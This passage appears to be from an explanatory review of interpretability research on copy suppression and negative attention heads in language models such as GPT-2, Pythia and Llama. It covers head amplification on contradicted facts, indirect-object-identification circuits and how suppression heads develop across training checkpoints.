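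The invented logits below show how the same operation can help in one case and hurt in the other. The heads lower the stated word's logit by 1 at normal strength and by α when amplified.

| Statement in the prompt | α | "Google" | "Apple" | "the" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False (Google) | 1 | 15 | 13 | 12 | Google |
| False (Google) | 5 | 11 | 13 | 12 | Apple |
| True (Apple) | 1 | 10 | 17 | 12 | Apple |
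| True (Apple) | 10 | 10 | 8 | 12 | the |

In the second row, "Apple" becomes the top prediction only because it previously had the second-highest logit. If the model had learned the fact less well and given "Apple" a logit of 11.5, amplifying the heads would have produced "the".

In 62.3% of the GPT-2 Small prompts, the subject contains the right answer, as in a question about who makes the Toyota Corolla. Campregher et al. separated these prompts from the rest. At α = 10, GPT-2 Small gave the true word in 71% of the prompts with such a hint but in only 23% of those without. In 45% of the prompts without a hint, it gave neither the true word nor the false one.

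Many of the true answers may not be recalled at all. Once the heads suppress the false word, the model may instead copy the answer from the subject. Pythia-6.9B does better without hints, and amplification raises its share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. Campregher et al. attribute this to the larger model's better factual recall.

Campregher et al. favour general suppression as the explanation. Their results clearly rule out a head that suppresses only false words, but the head could still suppress false words more than true ones. The experiment multiplies the head's attention to the stated word by α, and L10H7's OV circuit suppresses almost any word the head attends to. With a large enough α, even slight attention to a true word would suppress it substantially.

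A sharper test would compare the heads' normal attention to the stated word in the two versions of each prompt. A head that responds selectively to false statements should attend less to "Apple" when the statement is true than to "Google" when it is false. A copy suppression head should attend more to "Apple", because copying and recall both support that word, which makes the prediction stronger.

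The amplification is also an unreliable way to improve accuracy. Dotsinski and colleagues report that it is ineffective in subject areas with few prompts, and more than half of the GPT-2 Small prompts come from just two areas, vehicles and computing.

### GPT-2 Medium and a negative head that helps

In GPT-2 Medium, the two heads that ranked highest on McDougall and colleagues' QK test were among the three most negative heads on the IOI task. A random ranking of the model's 384 heads would put two of those three at the top about once in 25,000 tries. This is good evidence that the QK half of the mechanism exists outside GPT-2 Small, but it doesn't show how much of either head's behaviour is copy suppression.

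In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied the IOI circuit in the same model and found a negative head, L19H1, that helps with the task. Like L10H7, it lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, but it attends to the second mention of the repeated name. On the usual prompt, it would lower the logit of "John" and so widen the gap between "Mary" and "John". In their path patching, it was the most important head for the logit difference.

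A head that widens the gap is unlikely to be one of the three that narrow it most, so GPT-2 Medium appears to have negative heads of both kinds. The two accounts don't fully agree, because Merullo and colleagues describe L19H1 as the only active negative head in the circuit.

L19H1's output fits copy suppression, but its attention pattern doesn't. Several mover heads in earlier layers have already raised the logit of "Mary" by layer 19, so a copy suppression head would attend to "Mary", as L10H7 does in GPT-2 Small. Merullo and colleagues traced L19H1's queries mainly to L16H0, L18H2 and L18H9, a mostly different set of heads from those that steer the mover heads. They found no obvious pattern in what L16H0 and L18H2 attend to.

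One proposed explanation is that a larger model may be able to direct its negative heads separately from its mover heads. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is far smaller than GPT-2 Medium and also has a head, L8H9, that lowers the prediction of the repeated name.

### Forcing the head to act

Merullo and colleagues then tried a second task, Colored Objects. After one solved example, the model reads that a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter are on the table, and has to name the color of the pencil. GPT-2 Medium always answered with one of the three colors but was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

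L19H1 contributes little to this task, accounting for only about 1% of the logit difference. It puts most of its attention on the first token, which usually means that a head is inactive, and typically less than 5% on the color words. The S-inhibition heads, which keep the mover heads from attending to "John" in the IOI task, are active but don't single out the wrong colors.

The team forced these heads to divide their attention equally between the two wrong colors.

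| Heads forced to attend to the wrong colors | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| L19H1 | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

Forcing all four heads introduced no new mistakes. The result for L19H1 is strong evidence that its OV circuit isn't limited to names, because the head suppresses colors just as readily once it attends to them. But GPT-2 Medium has no signal to direct the head on this task, and the researchers had to know the right answer to decide where it should attend. The result is therefore little evidence of what the model could do by itself.

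### Pythia and the effect of the search method

McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression heads in models as large as Pythia-6B, although the Pythia heads were weaker than L10H7. The Pythia models lack dropout and use separate matrices for embedding and unembedding, so copy suppression requires neither dropout nor a shared matrix. A shared matrix could still strengthen it, because the strongest negative heads in their study were in GPT-2 Small and Stanford's GPT models, all of which use a shared matrix.

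*Copying Before Suppression* mean-ablates each head in the fully trained Pythia model and picks the one whose removal most weakens the preference for the correct name.

| Model | Selected head | Average attention from END to the second mention of the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | L8H9 | 0.934 |
| Pythia-410M | L12H12 | 0.336 |
| Pythia-1B | L11H0 | 0.527 |

All three heads behave as suppressors of the repeated name, so they resemble L19H1 in GPT-2 Medium more than L10H7.

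The search selects heads only for helpfulness, so these results don't show that Pythia's negative heads are mostly helpful. It could never have returned L9H5, the head in Pythia-160M that lowers the correct name. McDougall and colleagues' IOI score has the opposite bias. It is high for heads that lower the correct name, so a head like L8H9 that attends almost entirely to the repeated name would score near zero. Counting negative heads by either measure alone would miss many that the other finds.

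The effects of heads also depend more on the subject matter in Pythia-6.9B than in GPT-2 Small. Campregher et al. grouped the prompts that contradict a fact by the type of answer (a location, a language or an organization). In GPT-2 Small, L10H7 and L11H10 vary in strength between groups but always favour the true word. In Pythia-6.9B, some heads matter in one group and hardly at all in another. L20H18, the head that favours the true word most strongly, writes along directions associated with places and languages and has little effect on organizations.

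One head, L24H5, promotes the false word for locations and the true word for languages. Its average effect across all prompts is only 0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.78, so a search based on averages over a mixed set of prompts would miss it.

Campregher et al. suggest that heads become more specialized as models grow. Their evidence comes from only one small GPT-2 and one large Pythia, which differ in much more than size, and they say a proper test needs models of several sizes from the same family.

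### Llama-2

McDougall and colleagues also examined Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The clearest copy suppression heads were L26H28 in the 7B model and L30H24 in the 13B model. Both heads suppress copied tokens on web text and on repeated random tokens, but their direct effects are much smaller than those of the best heads in smaller models.

Their explanation is that models with more heads spread the same behaviour across more of them. Llama-2 7B has 1,024 heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 Small. If 20 heads each lowered a copied word's logit by 0.1, together they would lower it as much as two heads that each lowered it by 1.0, though none of the 20 would stand out. Testing this would require adding up the suppression across all heads in each model, because comparing only the strongest heads can't distinguish weaker suppression from suppression spread across more heads.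 Logits can also differ in scale between models, which makes raw sizes hard to compare.

On IOI prompts, the direct effects in Llama-2 were smaller still, and the heads didn't divide into positive and negative groups. McDougall and colleagues conclude that these models do the task in a qualitatively different way, perhaps without attending directly back to the correct name. Researchers first found the negative heads in GPT-2 Small using IOI prompts, and probably wouldn't have found any in Llama-2 this way.

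The team projected heads' outputs onto the unembedding directions and found no other head with as clean a result as L10H7. However, they repeatedly found heads in Llama models whose OV matrices had mostly negative eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If a head's OV matrix has an eigenvalue of −0.5 for some vector, the head reads that vector at the attended position and writes −0.5 times that vector at the current position.

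Negative eigenvalues of W_OV suggest suppression but don't establish it. A head that reverses what it reads might be clearing away an earlier component's output, as the heads that Janiak and colleagues studied do, without opposing any prediction. A suppression head can also lack negative eigenvalues. In the three-token model from the weight tests, W_OV turns (x, y) into (−y, x), which is a quarter turn. No nonzero real vector stays on the same line after a quarter turn, so the eigenvalues are imaginary, i and −i. But the complete OV table, which includes the effective embedding and the unembedding, has eigenvalues −1, −1 and 0. The suppression shows up only after accounting for how the model represents a word it has read and a word it predicts. The eigenvalues of either matrix also don't show where the head attends.

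### Newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 covers newer models but mostly measures suppression in particular tasks and doesn't test the full mechanism. Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the experiments with contradicted facts on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. They found much less specialization among its heads, and no pair with the same role as L10H7 and L11H10. One head, L27H20, contributes heavily to the false word. Support for the true word is spread over many heads, with L28H15 and L31H14 contributing most.

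This result agrees with the Llama-2 results but comes from a different task, so the IOI prompts probably don't explain why Llama lacks a single strong suppression head. Both results still depend on examining heads one at a time.

Some tasks require a model to avoid words it has already used. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) studies how models including Llama-3-8B-Instruct list several correct answers to a question, such as cities in a country, songs by an artist or films with an actor. It compares the outputs of the MLP layers with and without attention from the last position to the earlier answers. With this attention, the MLP layers contribute less to the logit of every answer already given and more to the logit of every new one. Attention apparently carries information about the earlier answers to the MLP layers, which use it to lower those answers' logits.

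The result resembles copy suppression, but the final step takes place in the MLP layers, whereas L10H7 both finds the word and lowers its logit. Most of the attention heads also moderately promote some tokens and suppress others, so sorting them into positive and negative heads would be misleading here. These mixed roles don't rule out copy suppression, since L10H7 also slightly raises the logits of other words when it lowers one, but they make a description in terms of single heads less useful.

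*From Copying to Composition* (2026) selects attention heads that favour either a copied answer or the correct one in Qwen3, OLMo-2 and Pythia models. In models that rarely copy, the selected heads that favour the correct answer account for 14% to 64% of all heads' direct contributions towards it. The selection is fairly stable across prompts. When the procedure ran separately on two sets of prompts, the overlap between the selected heads (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) was at least 0.67 in five of the six models that rarely copy, and 0.43 in the sixth, OLMo-2-13B.

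These heads are reasonable candidates for further study. To find out whether any of them is a copy suppression head, one would have to measure each head's effect on each answer separately, then check whether the head's attention to the copied word rises and falls with the model's prediction of that word.

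## Training checkpoints: when suppression develops

Experiments on finished models show what negative heads do, but not why training produces them. McDougall and colleagues offered three theories and suggested testing each on checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. The most detailed checkpoint evidence comes from later work on Pythia models. It concerns heads that help with the IOI task by lowering the repeated name's logit, whereas L10H7 and L11H10 in GPT-2 Small hurt performance by lowering the correct name's logit.

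### Three theories of why negative heads form

One theory is that negative heads reduce overconfidence. Once a model is nearly certain of a word, raising its logit further lowers the loss only slightly if the word comes next, but increases the loss much more if it doesn't. L10H7 does improve GPT-2 Small's calibration, but this could be a by-product of correcting bad copies. McDougall and colleagues suggested taking a negative head just as it forms and finding the text where it lowers the loss most. If the theory is right, the model should have been nearly certain of a wrong word there.

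Another theory is that early heads learn to copy words indiscriminately, because most words become more likely once a text has used them, and negative heads then form to correct this copying. The behavior on "All's fair in love and" fits this theory, but it was observed in the fully trained model, where the correction would look the same whatever had caused it. The proposed test is whether negative heads form at the same time as other heads begin to copy.

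The third theory is that negative heads might cancel a tendency to predict the current token again, which arises in models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. If so, tokens should mostly attend to themselves in these heads early in training. The theory can't explain the negative heads in Pythia, which uses separate matrices.

The first two theories don't explain why a model would learn to suppress copying when training could simply weaken the heads that copy too much. One possible explanation is that several heads copy the same word without access to each other's output, while a later head can read their combined prediction and correct it.

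McDougall and colleagues also warn that the reason a head forms may differ from its main use in the finished model. L10H7 might have formed for some other reason and only later begun to suppress related forms, such as " prison" after " prisons".

### A period when Pythia prefers the wrong name

In *Copying Before Suppression* (October 2026), Dahiya and Blondin measured accuracy on the IOI task at checkpoints throughout the training of Pythia-160M, 410M and 1B. They defined accuracy as the share of prompts where the correct name ("Mary") had a higher logit than the repeated one ("John"). A model that hasn't learned the task should score about 50%.

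Accuracy in all three models started near 50%, fell well below it and then recovered to nearly 100%. The lowest accuracy was 31.7% for Pythia-160M and 29.3% for the 410M model, both at step 2000 of 143,000, and 36.3% for the 1B model, at step 1000. Meanwhile, Pythia-160M's average loss on a fixed sample of its training data kept falling, from 3.73 at step 1000 to 3.14 at step 2000 and 2.68 at step 10,000, so the loss alone would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

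At the low point early in training, Pythia-160M favored the wrong name, "John", but with little confidence. It gave "John" an average probability of 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and on 98.7% of prompts its most likely next token was neither name. The average logit difference was −0.753, or odds of about 2 to 1 for "John" over "Mary".

The dip also appears in other training runs and on other sentences. Nine other runs of Pythia-160M, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, all fell below 50%, to an average of 27.7%. On 34 hand-written sentences with more varied wording, the official 160M model got only one right at its low point.

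Dahiya and Blondin then looked for the prompt position that caused the preference. In layers 3 to 5 of Pythia-160M, they replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with the state from a prompt that had a different name there. This raised the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200 at the low point, but lowered it from 3.790 to −0.333 in the finished model. Random vectors of the same length had almost the same effects, so the change came from disrupting the original state, not from introducing another name. The original state therefore pushes the prediction towards "John" early in training, but the finished model relies on it to rank "Mary" above "John".

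### Heads that copy the repeated name

To find out which heads cause the early preference, Dahiya and Blondin used separate prompts for choosing heads and for testing them:

1. They replaced each head's output individually. They kept a head only if this raised the correct name's probability and also its lead over the stronger of two rivals, the repeated name and an unrelated third name. In Pythia-160M, 21 of 144 heads passed.
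2. They ranked these heads on a second set of prompts and fixed the selection.
3. They averaged each selected head's output at END over prompts in which no name repeats.
4. On new prompts, which shared no names or templates with those in step 3, they replaced the heads' outputs with these averages.

At the low points, the replacement raised the logit difference by 0.804 in the 160M model, 0.285 in the 410M model and 0.381 in the 1B model, so the selected heads had been lowering it. The correct name's lead over both rivals also grew on average, but the gain was clearly above zero only in the 160M and 410M models.

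A head can raise the logit of "John" without copying it from the text, so the researchers ran a more specific test. At the first "John", they replaced only what the selected heads read with the vectors those heads would have read if another name had been there. In Pythia-160M, the logit of "John" fell by 2.0 and that of the other name rose by 2.3. The heads' output changed with the name they read, which is good evidence of copying.

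The researchers also compared the selected heads with 200 sets of other heads that had similar attention and output. In the official 160M model, replacing the selected heads raised the logit difference by 1.092 on a new set of prompts, while replacing any comparison set raised it by at most 0.056. This gap nearly disappeared in a second 160M model that the researchers had trained separately, where the increase was 0.319 for the selected heads and 0.316 for the best comparison set.

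The early preference for "John" may arise because the name appears in two places the model can copy from, while "Mary" appears in only one. The experiments are evidence against another explanation, that the model detects the repetition and further increases the repeated name's logit. If it did, having "John" in both positions should raise the "John" logit by more than the sum of the two separate effects. In Pythia-160M, the combined effect was about 1.05 lower than that sum.

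### L8H9 from the first steps to the last

Dahiya and Blondin started from the suppressing heads they had selected in the finished models. In Pythia-160M, the selected head is L8H9. Removing it lowers the logit difference from 3.790 to 1.131 but leaves accuracy at 0.777. They then measured the same head at earlier checkpoints. The last column gives the projection of its output onto the unembedding direction of the repeated name. A negative value means that the head lowers that name's logit.

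| Training step | Attention from END to the second "John" | Projection on "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2000 (lowest accuracy) | 0.0088 | −0.034 |
| 3000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| 143,000 (finished) | 0.934 | −6.22 |

L8H9 is almost inactive at the checkpoint where the model is most wrong. A thousand steps later, its attention to the second "John" has reached about 90% of its final value, but the projection has reached only about 20%. The head seems to learn where to attend before it learns to strongly suppress the token it attends to.

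L12H12 in the 410M model shows a similar pattern. Its attention to the repeated name's second mention rises from 0.062 at the low point to 0.722 at step 3000, then drops to 0.336 by the end. The projection keeps becoming more negative, from −0.005 at the low point to −0.246 at step 3000 and −2.10 at the end. L11H0 in the 1B model was measured only at the low point and the end, so the measurements don't show which of the two properties developed first.

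### Moving mature weights into the early model

In the trace, suppression strengthens around the time accuracy recovers, but many other things change then too. To test whether the head's own learning matters, Dahiya and Blondin copied its final query, key, value and output weights into the model at the low point, changing nothing else. The last column shows how much of the gap between the early and final logit differences this closed.

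| Model | Head | Early logit difference | With the head's final weights | Accuracy with the final weights | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | L8H9 | −0.753 | +0.849 | 0.687 | 35.3% |
| Pythia-410M | L12H12 | −0.702 | +1.876 | 0.893 | 67.9% |
| Pythia-1B | L11H0 | −0.543 | +0.984 | 0.810 | 40.5% |

In each model, the final weights of one head are enough to reverse the average preference. Copying the final weights of eight randomly chosen heads closed only −4.7%, 10.7% and 5.9% of the gap, so the effect doesn't come from importing mature weights in general. (The random sets excluded the suppressing head and the strongest supporters of the correct name.)

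The early head also differed from the final one in more than strength. When the researchers multiplied L8H9's output at the low point by 16, the logit difference moved only from −0.753 to −0.535.

The transplanted head computes its attention from the early model's residual stream. Since it works there, at least some of the information it uses to find the repeated name must already exist by step 2000, before the early model's own head has learned to use it. The remaining gap is partly due to missing support for "Mary". In the 410M model, adding the final weights of eight heads that promote the correct name raised the share of the gap closed from 67.9% to 88.1%.

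### Does L8H9 respond to a prediction?

L8H9 attends to the repeated name and lowers its logit, but this is copy suppression only if the head attends to the name because earlier layers predicted it.

The most relevant test in *Copying Before Suppression* replaces the first MLP layer's output with its output on a prompt where no name repeats. In the finished 160M model, this reduced L8H9's attention to the second "John" from 0.93 to 0.68. Attention from the corresponding heads fell from 0.34 to 0.16 in the 410M model and from 0.53 to 0.28 in the 1B model, so these heads depend partly on information from the start of the network. But the edit changes the evidence of repetition, the identity of the name at that position and anything later layers compute from them, including predictions, so the test can't distinguish a response to a predicted name from a response to a repeated one.

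Dahiya and Blondin also isolated the direct connection from the first MLP layer to the head, which carried none of the effect on attention. They conclude that the information passes through intermediate components, which they did not identify. The setup may partly explain why the direct effect was exactly zero. In Pythia, the first MLP layer's output depends only on the token at its own position, and END has the same token in both prompts. If they changed only the head's query at END, the direct connection could not have had any effect.

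No experiment in the paper or its appendices alters the prediction of "John" at L8H9's input and measures whether the head's attention changes in response. L8H9 is a suppressing head, but the paper does not show that it meets the full definition of copy suppression.

There are also reasons to doubt that a prediction alone directs L8H9's attention. L8H9 puts 93% of its attention on the second "John". A head that looked only for the predicted name should attend to the first "John" as well, so L8H9 must also use position or some sign of repetition. Of the 21 heads that copied the repeated name at the low point, nine are in layer 8 or later, so they can't influence L8H9's attention. The other twelve could, and replacing only their contribution to L8H9's query, as McDougall and colleagues did with the name movers and L10H7, would show whether they do.

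In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges and colleagues interpret Pythia's suppressing heads as copy suppression. They write that both names are already strongly predicted at the input to these heads, which then lower the prediction for the name that appears more often. They also report that in Pythia-160M the S-inhibition heads steer the name movers but not the copy suppression heads, which rules out the S-inhibition heads as the source of the suppression signal.

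A head counted as a copy suppression head in the analysis if it scored above 10% on the measure based on copy suppression-preserving ablation. This threshold is low given how high ordinary heads score in GPT-2 Small, and the measure doesn't test whether a prediction caused the head's attention.

### Heads that gain and lose a function

Tigges and colleagues searched for the IOI circuit separately at each checkpoint of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They scored every head in each circuit for name moving and for copy suppression, then added up the scores at each checkpoint. Name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, during or just before the rise in performance. Copy suppression heads appeared over the same period, but how quickly and strongly they developed varied.

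At 2.1 million tokens per step, the period runs from about step 950 to step 3800, which includes both the low point of Pythia-160M and the checkpoint where L8H9 becomes active. Copying and suppression therefore look almost simultaneous on that scale, and this doesn't contradict the finding that copying comes first.

Tigges and colleagues also found that heads can lose a function. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Four billion tokens is roughly step 1900, just before accuracy reaches its low point. L4H6 is also one of the 21 heads that Dahiya and Blondin found copying the wrong name at that low point. The same copying can therefore count as name moving when the head copies the correct name, "Mary", or as a harmful influence when it copies "John".

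The circuit's overall procedure changed much less than the set of heads that carried it out. At the checkpoints tested after the circuit had formed, name movers and copy suppression heads together accounted for more than 70% of all heads' direct effect on the answer. Tigges and colleagues suggest that self-repair may help keep performance steady while individual heads change roles, but they did not test this.

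Studies that pick a head from the finished model and trace it back through training can miss other heads that performed the same function earlier and then lost it. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) searched for induction heads independently at each checkpoint in three models with about a billion parameters. The heads in the circuit when it first formed overlapped with those in the final circuit by only about a third, and some of the strongest early heads had lost the function by the end of training.

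L8H9, the most important suppressing head in the finished model, was inactive at step 2000, but other heads may have suppressed names then and faded later. If so, they were too weak to stop the model from preferring "John". Dahiya and Blondin also followed a larger group of suppressing heads in their separately trained 160M model. The copying heads were already harmful at step 1800, the earliest checkpoint tested, and the suppressing group first became reliably helpful at step 6000. The evidence for this order therefore depends less on a single head, but they chose the group from the finished model too, so it could also omit heads that faded earlier.

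### What the order supports

If negative heads form to correct naive copying, copying must develop first. The Pythia results fit this prediction, as do results from two GPT-2 Small models that Stanford researchers trained independently. At step 1500, both models preferred the repeated name, and replacing the head that would later suppress it changed the logit difference by only about −0.002. By the end of training, the same replacement lowered the logit difference by 1.928 in one model and 1.506 in the other. The two suppressing heads are L10H10 and L10H7. L10H7 has the same number as the negative head in OpenAI's model only by coincidence, and Dahiya and Blondin selected both heads because they raise the logit difference.

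The order is only limited support for this theory, because the overconfidence theory also predicts it. A model has to make confident predictions before a head can temper them. However, when L8H9 starts to develop, Pythia-160M gives "John" a probability of about 2.4%, which counts against the overconfidence theory because it is far from the near-certainty that the theory describes. But the head learns from ordinary text, not IOI prompts, and the model may already have given some copied words in that text high probabilities. Nobody has reported the proposed test, which would look at the text where the newly formed head helps most.

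These results don't support the shared-matrix theory, because the order is the same in Pythia, which has separate matrices, and in the Stanford models, which share one. A shared matrix should also create a tendency to repeat the current token from the start of training, so a head that cancels this tendency would be useful very early. The Stanford heads have no effect at step 1500, which is slight evidence against the theory, though measuring the preference between two names could miss a head that suppresses the current token.

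Dahiya and Blondin say they do not explain why copying develops first, but they suggest two possibilities. Suppression may become useful only once the model can produce the repeated name as a candidate, which is close to the naive copying theory. Or the order may come from the training data, if copying helps predict the training text more often than making an exception does. Suppression could then develop later because it is needed less often, without copying having caused it.

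Their experiments with small models trained from scratch show that the training data can affect how accuracy changes during training. When IOI-like sentences made up 5% or 15% of the training sequences, accuracy on new names dipped below 50% and then recovered, in all three runs at each rate. At 30%, accuracy was already above 50% at the first checkpoint after the start, so there was either no dip or one too brief to catch. Two other models, trained only on ordinary web text, developed a slight preference for the repeated name but never a strong one for the correct name. These experiments didn't trace any suppressing heads, so they are better evidence about the dip than about the origin of suppression.

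Dahiya and Blondin propose separating the two possibilities by changing how copying develops during training and measuring the effect on suppression. If suppression is a response to copying, delaying the copying heads should delay the suppressing heads. If the timing of suppression is instead determined by how often exceptions occur in the data, it should depend much less on when copying appears.

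None of these studies follows a head like L10H7, which lowers the correct name's logit, through training. The Stanford models would suit such a study because they have saved checkpoints and some of the strongest negative heads that McDougall and colleagues found. Selecting heads by what they suppress on web text, rather than by whether they help on IOI prompts, would avoid leaving out heads that hurt performance on those prompts.
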